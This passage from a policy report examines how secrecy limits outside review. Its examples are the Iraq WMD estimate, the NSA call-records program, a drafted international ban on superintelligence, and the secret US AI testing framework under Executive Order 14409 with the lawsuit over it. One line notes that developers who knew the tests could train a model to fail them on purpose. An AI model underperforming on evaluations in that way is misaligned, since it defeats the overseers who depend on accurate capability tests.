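Publishing the full estimate would have shown that the agencies disagreed, but it would still have misled readers about the weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined whether the raw reports supported the estimate, not whether it was accurate, and found that most of the main judgements were overstated or unsupported. For example, most of the reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question directly.

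The committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors, so they treated a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its programs successfully. They tended to dismiss informants who denied that the weapons existed. The agencies had procedures for assigning people to argue the opposite case but did not use them. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the errors.

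A legislator with a clearance who read only the estimate would therefore have made much the same mistake as the public. The committee's staff found the problem only after a year of work, more than 200 interviews and more than 30,000 pages of documents beyond the 15,000 they first received. The White House still refused to let them see the relevant daily briefings to the president.

#### The inspectors' public findings

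International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported to the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003. In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei reported that the agency had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program.

His account of the tubes was detailed enough for outside engineers to assess. Iraq had given the inspectors design documents, purchase records, meeting minutes and samples. These showed that Iraq had been trying to copy a foreign rocket since before 1987 and had repeatedly changed the specifications when its copies failed. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and would have needed considerable redesign to work in them. They also found that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to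 Iraq were not authentic. The State Department's intelligence bureau had already written in a dissent that reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious", but the public could not read the dissent until July 2003.

The evidence on chemical and biological weapons was less complete. According to the United Nations (2003), Hans Blix, whose commission looked for these weapons and for missiles, had found no mobile or underground weapons plants. But Iraq still could not account for all its old stocks, and Blix said he needed more months to reach conclusions.

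The CIA rejected the finding on the tubes and suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) reported that searchers had found no such weapons after the invasion, as of July 2004.

### The telephone records program

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of millions of Americans' telephone calls. The article drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government then confirmed the program, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after September 11, and on court orders renewed about every 90 days. The records showed which numbers had called each other, but not what people said. If analysts had reason to link a number to terrorism, they could examine five years of its calls, then the calls of every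 number it had been in contact with, and then the calls of those numbers' contacts.

#### How 54 cases became 54 attacks

ProPublica's *Claim on "Attacks Thwarted" by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) recounts that President Obama spoke of "at least 50 threats that have been averted" two weeks after the first disclosures. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was more careful in a speech the agency published, citing 54 cases in which surveillance had "contributed to our understanding" and had often helped to disrupt a plot. The 54 cases came from both the telephone program and the collection of foreigners' messages under Section 702.

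Other versions of the claim were less careful. ProPublica found that a slide shown during one of Alexander's speeches read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". In a clip played on WNYC Studios' *Not All Plots, Not All Thwarted*, Representative James Lankford credited surveillance with stopping 54 plots "here in the United States". According to a transcript on the blog emptywheel, Alexander answered "Yes" at a Senate hearing that October when Patrick Leahy asked whether he agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

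#### What the cleared reviewers found

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency within the executive branch, had access to the secret files. For its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), board members read classified documents, watched a demonstration of the program at the NSA and questioned officials. For each case, they asked what the telephone records had accomplished and whether investigators could have done the same by requesting the records of particular suspects. They sent the intelligence agencies their draft account of the program's effectiveness for fact-checking, but did not share their conclusions.

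The count shrank at each step:

| What was counted | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Cases on the agencies' list for both programs | 54 |
| Cases in which investigators used the telephone records | 12 |
| Cases in which the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Cases in which the records directly helped discover or disrupt a plot | 0 |

In five of the 12 cases, the records merely suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. The Board accepted that this can save investigators time. In most of the others, the records repeated what the FBI had already learned by other means.

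The exception was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who was convicted in 2013 of sending money to the Somali group Al Shabaab but was not accused of planning an attack. The NSA had noticed an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia. But the FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number was already connected to open investigations, so the Board thought agents might well have found him anyway.

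Officials also compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The Board replied that the program had given no warning of several terrorist incidents, including the attempted bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day and of Times Square. Officials also argued that the program might have located Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, when he telephoned a safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The Board answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked telephone companies for only the records of calls to that number.

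This is unusually good evidence, because the agencies chose the cases and had every reason to pick strong ones. The Board could have missed benefits that nobody recorded, but deterrence was probably not one of them, since few terrorists could have been deterred by a program they had not heard of.

#### What the leak, the debate and the review each added

Without the leak, the Board would probably not have examined the program in 2013. Its members had previously made the other surveillance program a priority. A week after the first article, 13 senators asked for an unclassified report on both. The agencies compiled their list of successes only after the leak. Snowden's disclosures revealed that the program existed, but settling the dispute over its value required different evidence.

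Journalists and senators showed that officials were misdescribing the 54 cases, and they came surprisingly close to the Board's conclusion. At the October hearing, Leahy recalled earlier testimony by the NSA's deputy director that the telephone records had been decisive in only one case. In December, a federal judge cited ProPublica's article in a ruling that the program was probably unconstitutional.

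The cleared reviewers could explain why the other 11 cases added so little and why even the Moalin case was doubtful. According to the Cato Institute, a second group with access, appointed by President Obama, had already concluded in December 2013 that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks". In 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA could still obtain records connected to specific targets.

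#### The successor program

The new program was legally narrower but still very large. The NSA received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report on the program. FCW reported that the 2018 records came from only 11 targets.

The program cost over $100 million in three years, according to the Board's report, and the NSA kept finding errors in the data. The program led to 15 intelligence reports, and the Board's report says that the FBI received unique information in only two instances. That comes to nearly $7 million per intelligence report and at least $50 million per instance of unique information. These figures do not show how valuable that information was.

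*Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* recalls that the NSA suspended the program and decommissioned the equipment while the Board was still reviewing it. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently, but Congress let it lapse in March 2020.

### Sound evidence and selection bias

Claims based on secret evidence are sometimes right. The Iraq estimate said that Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly farther than the 150 kilometers the UN allowed, and the Senate committee found this consistent with the raw reports. Experts advising the UN inspectors later concluded that every version of one of these missiles, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the limit. By March 7, 2003, the inspectors had supervised the destruction of 34 Al Samoud 2 missiles.

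The NSA also had a clear success in September 2009. While monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, it intercepted an email from someone in the United States asking him for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. Zazi abandoned the plot when he realized that the authorities were watching him, and he later pleaded guilty. Officials often cited the case in defense of the telephone records program, but the records had supplied only a phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

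Outsiders could eventually check both successes, because the UN measured the missiles and Zazi went to court. Many other correct assessments probably stay secret, since governments rarely order inquiries into estimates that turned out to be right. Suppose agencies write 100 assessments, 90 right and ten wrong. If investigators examine half of the wrong ones and one in 30 of the right ones, the public will hear about five failures and three successes. More than 60 percent of the assessments known to the public would then be wrong, compared with 10 percent of all assessments.

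Agencies create the opposite bias when they choose which successes to announce, as they did with the 54 cases. Some failures also stay hidden, especially when an agency exaggerates a danger and nothing happens to expose the mistake. The two examples therefore show how assessments and claims of success can mislead, but not how often they do.

Agencies sometimes underestimate or miss a danger instead of exaggerating it. American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and failed to detect the September 11 plot. An agency that exaggerates may be overcorrecting for an earlier failure, as the analysts who later overestimated Iraq's weapons programs apparently were, rather than trying to protect its budget.

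### What outsiders can test

Outsiders cannot judge an agency's reasoning from one result because, as the Senate committee observed, a careful analyst can be completely wrong and a careless one completely right. Outsiders can learn more from a long record of forecasts, if the agency states what it expects to happen, by when and with what probability.

The Iraq estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons program, but it mostly expressed likelihood in words such as "probably". The analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and low confidence in their view of whether Saddam Hussein would attack the United States. The public paper left out these confidence ratings. Publishing them would not have prevented the main error, because the analysts were most confident about the weapons that nobody found.

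If an agency gave numerical probabilities for its forecasts, outsiders could check whether it is overconfident. Of 20 forecasts given a probability of 90 percent each, about 18 should come true. If only 12 do, the agency has almost certainly overstated its confidence, because the chance of 12 or fewer coming true would be about one in 2,400 if the probabilities were right. This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. Twenty judgements that all rest on the assumption that Iraq is hiding weapons will tend to be right or wrong together.

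Forecasts by enforcement agencies are also hard to check because the agencies act on them. If an agency predicts an attack and then intervenes, there may be no attack whether or not the prediction was right. After the United States invaded, no one could test the Iraq estimate's forecast of a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009. Outsiders could instead score forecasts about things that inspectors can check soon, such as whether a suspected factory contains a particular machine. Agencies could often publish these scores after a delay without describing their sources.

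Dissents are useful if readers know who disagrees and why. Inspectors' findings supported the Energy Department on the tubes and the State Department on the uranium from Africa. The Senate committee thought the Air Force's view of the unmanned aircraft fit the raw reports better than the main text did. A reader who knew which agencies had dissented, and what each specialized in, would have had good reason to doubt the estimate's judgements on all three subjects. But agreement is weak evidence when agencies share the same reports and assumptions. The estimate's main conclusions record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

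Independent estimates can check those shared assumptions. In its *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that the intelligence failure in Iraq had been evident from open sources "for many months". The statement came more than a year after the war began, so it does not show that outsiders could have known beforehand. The inspectors' nuclear findings are better evidence because they were public before the invasion. But the inspectors could visit Iraqi factories and read the rocket designs, which ordinary researchers could not do.

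## Secrecy in a proposed AI ban and in present government testing of AI

No country has banned advanced AI, but researchers have drafted a detailed ban, and its clauses show who would see the evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. They published the draft in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings the following July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). They concede that governments lack the political will to adopt it. The draft therefore shows what some well-informed supporters think a ban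 needs, which may differ a lot from what governments would accept.

The closest existing practice is an American program that tests AI models for hacking abilities. It is voluntary and bans nothing, but it has already led to a lawsuit over secrecy.

### The limits and their enforcers

Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, so the draft limits the computing that goes into training. It counts floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic:

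- The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may carry out smaller runs without permission.

The upper limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

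An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits, and either Council member could veto its decisions. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the director at any time. Each member country would give a domestic agency the power to penalize forbidden research. An American legislator reviewing the ban would therefore have to judge both an American agency and an international body that doesn't answer to Congress.

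### Who would see the records

| Source | What the technical body would receive | Who else would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | A register of large groups of chips, with their locations, updated at least every 90 days | The United States and China |
| Developers training models between the two limits | Supervised access to all code and training data | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve the run |
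| Researchers | Interviews, job histories and reports from auditors placed in high-risk organizations | The Executive Council, with as many sensitive details as possible kept confidential |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Findings relevant to the agreement | The Executive Council |
| Governments' spies and satellites | Whatever governments choose to share | The United States and China |

Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on checking compliance for themselves. This is a real safeguard because, if the technical body overlooked a secret project in one country, the other would have the data and a strong motive to object. The Atomic Energy Commission never faced a rival with that much information.

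But the clause conflicts with two others. One requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese data center, the body would have to keep the engineer's name confidential and also give China everything it received. The other requires the body to protect governments' secrets, yet it would have to pass American intelligence about China straight to China. Intelligence agencies would probably share very little on those terms. Negotiators would have to allow some filtering, and the body would then decide what even its two most powerful members could see.

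In their commentary on researcher interviews, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing secrecy practices from intelligence agencies, such as originator control, which they describe as a ban on passing information to third parties, "potentially even oversight bodies", without the supplier's permission. They suggest this as a precedent, and it is not a clause of the draft. If negotiators adopted it, a single refusal could keep a report from a legislature. If a report drew on material from five agencies, and each independently agreed to release its material 80 percent of the time, legislators would receive the whole report only about a third of the time.

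American records laws might not help much. The Freedom of Information Act applies only to American agencies, so requesters could ask for the American government's copies but not for the technical body's own files. Foreign governments would also have supplied much of the material in confidence, which would make it easy to classify.

#### An earlier draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty, spreads power among more countries than the later draft does. It is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The table compares the two drafts.

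| Matter | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and budget | A conference of all members, at least once a year | The Executive Council |
| Size of the Executive Council | 15 members, ten of them elected | Two members at first |
| Inspecting a suspected site | A majority of the Council must agree | Every Council member must agree |
| Information on declared training runs | Stays with the agency, unless it finds a violation and shows all members the evidence | Goes to the United States and China |

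Under the earlier draft, a country such as Brazil could question the agency's budget every year and would see the evidence of any violation in a declared training run. Under the later draft, it would depend on what the Council chose to share. Either Council member could also block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if fewer countries have to approve changes, and that American and Chinese participation matters most. They may be right that neither country would join on the earlier terms, but the later terms would bind most of the world's governments to a ban run by others.

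### Research controls

The draft restricts research because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once needed 10^24 operations would need about 4 × 10^21, which is too little to require approval.

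The restrictions would cover more powerful or efficient ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training them outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would label each restricted activity either Controlled, meaning governments must monitor it, or Banned. Member countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing Banned research. Work on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

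The main precedent for these controls is the Atomic Energy Act, under which nuclear information can be secret from the moment it is created. Scher and colleagues want the division to decide borderline cases, as the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration does for nuclear secrets. They also want each country to have a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A graduate student who accidentally discovered a much cheaper way to train models might therefore have to report it and keep it secret.

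In one respect the draft gives officials more freedom than the Atomic Energy Act. Only Congress can add a subject to the definition of Restricted Data, whereas the technical body could change the definition of restricted research, subject to the Council's veto. If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the definition's boundaries immediately for 30 days. This flexibility makes sense because someone might find a route to superintelligence that the original definition missed. But a critic would find it harder to show that the body had exceeded its powers, because the body could change them.

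### Publication and periodic reviews

If one country accuses another of a violation, the Council may ask the technical body to hold closed technical sessions. The draft's main provision for publishing the body's findings, in Article XIII, lets the Director-General share detailed information with member countries or the public if the Director-General judges that this may be necessary "to reduce the chance of human extinction from advanced AI".

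That test would allow a Director-General who discovered a new danger to publish it. It is less clear that it would allow them to publish a study finding the limits needlessly strict or an audit finding half the inspections useless. The Director-General could argue that honest reporting keeps a necessary ban credible, but nothing would require anyone to make that argument, and the Council could dismiss a Director-General who published too much.

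Scher and colleagues acknowledge the tension between publication and confidentiality, but reply that the IAEA also has a confidentiality rule and still publishes regular, detailed reports. The IAEA's example shows that publication is possible, but also that discretion has limits, since the agency withholds the longer report that outsiders would need to judge its inspectors' performance.

Every three years, the Council would have to invite all members to a conference to assess whether the agreement's purposes "are being realized". The draft takes this idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years. The assessment would cover how well the agreement was working. Members could also argue that the ban was no longer needed, but the clause does not require the technical body to give them evidence about that. Only the Council could amend the agreement, and it could ignore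 the members' recommendations.

The agreement has unlimited duration, so it would stay in force if the conference reached no conclusion or if the two Council members disagreed. The conference would therefore be less than a renewal review. By contrast, Section 702, the American surveillance power, lapses unless Congress acts. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips.

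A permanent agreement has an advantage over one with an expiry date. As the date approached, each country might secretly prepare to race the other, and those preparations could wreck the agreement early. Scher and colleagues also want to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. Regular reviews with published evidence would not create the same incentive to race, so the reasons for making the agreement permanent do not justify leaving the reviewers uninformed.

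### Who could learn that the danger had passed

Scher and colleagues want the ban to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it. Researchers in alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over many years, and experts would need to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other possible conditions are strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. The details remain open, and the clause on duration includes none of these conditions.

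Outsiders would have some evidence on whether the danger had passed and on whether the technical body had failed:

| Outsiders | Evidence on the danger | Evidence on the technical body |
|---|---|---|
| Other member governments | Published research, and whatever the Council shares | Their own intelligence, and answers to any complaint they make |
| The US Congress | Published research, and reports from the executive branch | The same reports, unless a supplier of secret information objects |
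| Independent researchers | Their own tests of existing models and small new ones | Public signs of large data centers, such as construction and power use |
| Journalists | Published research, and anything the Director-General releases | Leaks, and official statements after a use of force |

A very large failure would be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 H100s are easy to detect and that governments could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If inspectors kept missing small groups of chips, outsiders would be unlikely to find out, although a table of inspection results might reveal it.

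#### Whether the evidence for lifting the ban would be secret

The evidence that could justify lifting the ban might be restricted, though this is an inference from the draft and is only partly right.

The draft leaves a lot of useful research open, including alignment, which is not on its list of restricted subjects. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and anyone could download many of them. Researchers could keep studying those models and publishing the results. Without permission, they could also train new models using up to 10^22 operations, or about a week on 16 H100s. If alignment methods kept failing on these models, the public would probably find out.

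There would be much less evidence about more capable models, which matter most for lifting the ban. A method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. Under Article IV, the technical body could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe, as long as neither Council member objected. Researchers could presumably use this exception to test alignment methods, but the clause does not require anyone to publish the results. Some alignment methods might also make models more capable, and the body could then restrict those methods.

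Experts could hardly reach a public consensus if only some of them could read about the decisive experiments. A consensus among researchers with security clearances would be some evidence, but it could still be wrong. The analysts who misjudged Iraq's weapons also had clearances and largely agreed with one another.

A lack of evidence may be a bigger problem here than secrecy. If the body refused to allow experiments on more capable models, there would be no evidence for reviewers to read. The refusal might be wise, because such an experiment could be what the ban was meant to prevent. But legislators would then have to judge the danger from theory and tests of weaker models.

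#### Whistleblowers and public statements

The draft has unusually strong protections for whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement or other activities that seriously risk human extinction. Countries would have to offer them and their families asylum, and secrecy contracts could not stop them from making protected disclosures. The protections would encourage an engineer to report hidden chips, and they might cover an inspector who knew that a developer had evaded detection.

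The same protections would probably not cover an employee of the technical body who thought the danger had passed or the inspections were wasteful. They apply to reports made to the coalition or a government, so an employee who went to a newspaper would have to rely on national law. The channels would therefore do more to inform the body about violations than to inform the public about the body.

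Article XII allows countries, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware to stop someone from building superintelligence. A country that did so would have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could delay this statement until "security permits", and it would not have to include the evidence. Readers would be in much the same position as those who read the CIA's public paper on Iraq in 2002. The public record would also be one-sided, because a country that investigated a suspected project and found nothing would not have to publish a statement.

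### Replies on authoritarianism and urgency

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that concentrates chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They think shared international control, narrow powers and transparency measures could reduce the risk.

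This comparison supports a ban if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, but it does not show that the ban needs as much secrecy as the draft allows. For instance, the technical body could publish its total number of inspections without making superintelligence easier to build. Scher and colleagues mention transparency as a safeguard but do not include a general duty to publish.

They argue that governments should stop training well before it produces a dangerous system, because nobody knows how much more training that would take. In their view, waiting would also let chips spread and make later monitoring harder. They regard even a 10 percent chance of human extinction as unacceptable. This urgency helps explain why the draft favors quick decisions by a few people.

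If the ban's proponents are right about the stakes, legislators should demand very strong evidence before they lift it. Urgency is a good argument for letting the Director-General tighten a limit for 30 days without consulting everyone, but a weaker one for withholding evidence from a conference that meets every three years.

### First Amendment limits on classifying AI research

The current classification order covers only government information, so it would not apply to most private AI research. Congress could pass a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that using such a law to stop researchers from publishing would be a "classic prior restraint", a government order that blocks speech before it happens.

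American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

The government could struggle to show that the threat was immediate. Someone who read a paper on efficient training would still need chips, data, staff and time to build a dangerous model. Judge Warren stopped *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb even though building a bomb from it would have taken years. But his preliminary order is a weak precedent, and experts agree much less about what AI could do than they did about the hydrogen bomb.

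The law on software is also unsettled. In the 1990s an academic named Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license for his encryption program, Snuffle. He argued that the rules prevented him from teaching and publishing his work, and a federal district court agreed. The Supreme Court never considered the case, and Mark and Scher do not treat it as binding. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights.

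They see a better chance for a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the procedures are fair. Congress would have to authorize the system, and ordinary rulemaking might be too slow to keep up with AI. A ban could therefore restrict dangerous models without giving the government power over every related paper.

These obstacles could help outside review. A government that wanted to suppress a paper would have to convince a judge that the danger was real, even if it presented some of its evidence in secret. Judges would sometimes examine whether a restriction was needed as well as whether it was legal. But the First Amendment mainly protects people who want to speak, and it would not require an enforcing agency to publish its own inspection records or threat assessments.

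### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework within 60 days. It provides for the following steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model".
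2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A classified process measures the model's hacking abilities and sets the threshold.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners, who get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

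The order expressly does not authorize a compulsory license or approval for new models, but companies may still feel pressure to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that the arrangements could become requirements in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that knows this may doubt that it can safely refuse a voluntary test.

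Cooley, another law firm, pointed out in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) that the European Union's AI Act has public criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, whereas an American developer cannot look up the threshold its model has to cross.

Earlier American testing was not very open either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the federal center for testing AI models, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every leading company. The testers could publish results, but outsiders could not be sure of seeing any that embarrassed a company or the government. Under the new order, NIST is only consulted on the design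 of the system.

The administration announced in early August that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On September 10, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework.

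### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and science. According to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, the group accused the administration of withholding information about a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

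The government soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, welcomed the quick response but thought the records revealed very little. In September the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text and legal authority, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information on software weaknesses.

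On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on these subjects. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarized the government's index of the records:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
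|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The privilege claims cover legal advice, communications with the President and discussions before a decision. The cybersecurity law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The government argued that it could not release even part of any record. The index lists nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds when it published its account on November 6.

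#### The government's reasons

The government's letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This argument is easy to understand for the tests themselves, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and a foreign government might learn which kinds of attack worry the NSA. The threshold is more like an inspection rate. Companies that knew it could stay just below the limit, but they could also obey the rule without having to ask.

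The 46 pages about trusted partners account for most of what the government withheld. The government explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had supplied for national security purposes. Hackers could also use a list of partners to learn which organizations had early access to a powerful model. Those are fair reasons to withhold the names, but the government could still publish the number of partners or the criteria for choosing them.

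The case for withholding the framework itself is harder to assess. Constantin reported in August that it was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under the exemption for classified national security records. Officials may have classified it by then, part of it may have been classified all along, or the August report may have been wrong. The general procedure is unlikely to be very sensitive, since the executive order already describes much of it.

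#### The critics' case

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out Protect Democracy's argument that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get early access, without a law from Congress or any outside oversight. The group also argues that the administration has a record of favoring some companies and retaliating against others. The order's ban on compulsory licensing counts against the claim that officials decide which models companies may release. The complaint about early access is stronger, because the order gives the government a role in choosing the trusted partners.

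The secrecy may also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The government had given big companies a preview but largely left out developers of open-source models. A small developer would have to prepare for a test whose rules its largest competitors had already read.

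The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The federation proposes, among other remedies, independent assessors and published criteria for trusted partners. Its criticism would apply more strongly to the enforcer of an AI ban, which might also estimate the danger and report on its own success.

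The comparison with a ban has limits. The testing program is only a few months old, and one administration's habits may not last. A ban would need a published law or treaty, so its legal basis could not be secret. But the enforcer of a ban would hold more sensitive information than these testers do and would have stronger reasons to withhold it. Officials who will not release seven pages about a voluntary program would probably disclose little about a compulsory one.

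#### Whether there is much to hide

A Semafor columnist agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence and noted that governments don't approve medicines or cars that way. But he did not think the government was hiding a well-developed system, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". In his view, private companies know far more about AI safety than the government does, and nobody can certify that a model is safe. He saw the program's real value as letting officials learn early about new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway.

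The framework's seven pages leave little room for detailed procedures, which is consistent with this view, though the classified tests could be much longer. But if the framework contains little, releasing it would do little harm, and its lack of content would be worth knowing. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider whether to replace voluntary testing with federal requirements. To decide, legislators need to know whether the government has a working system or only a plan for one, and the public cannot tell either while the framework stays secret.

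## Reviewers with clearances and rules that force publication

Members of the public have to sue for records like the AI testing framework, but a legislature can send trusted people to read them. The United States has five main kinds of official reviewer with access to secrets, but none has both full access and freedom to publish.

| Reviewer | What it may see | What it may publish | Who can remove or block it | May it ask if an agency should exist? |
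|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees of Congress | Intelligence activities, on which the President must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Unclassified reports, and secrets if the full Senate or House votes to release them | Party leaders choose the members, and the President may tell only eight leaders about some covert action | Yes |
| GAO | Most agency records, but generally not core intelligence work | Audits, without the classified details | Congress can remove its head, and the President can stop it from suing for some intelligence records | Yes, though it usually asks about results and duplication |
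| Inspectors general | Records of their own agency | Reports, without the classified details | The President can remove them, and some department heads can halt an inquiry on national security grounds | Seldom, since their subject is waste, fraud and abuse |
| Courts | Evidence in the case, sometimes in private | Opinions, without the classified details | The government can claim the state secrets privilege | No |
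| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified files on counterterrorism | Unclassified reports, with members' dissents | The President has removed members, who are contesting this in court | Yes, for a counterterrorism program |

The Board's mandate is limited to counterterrorism, so under an AI ban Congress would probably have to extend it before the Board could examine AI inspectors.

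### The reviewers in late 2026

Members of Congress need no security clearance, although their staff do. The intelligence committees have the strongest claim to see secrets but less power to publish them. On March 17, 2026, the court that supervises Section 702 surveillance issued a secret opinion that renewed the program for a year, and the Justice Department sent it to Congress. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, reproduces a letter in which the Senate intelligence committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman asked the administration to release the opinion within 15 days, to inform the debate on renewal. A press release on Capitol Releases gives the deadline as May 15. The administration refused, as Wyden (2026) told other senators in a letter that June.

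The Senate could have voted to release the opinion anyway under its own rules, which date from 1976. It has apparently never used those rules to publish a secret over a president's objection.

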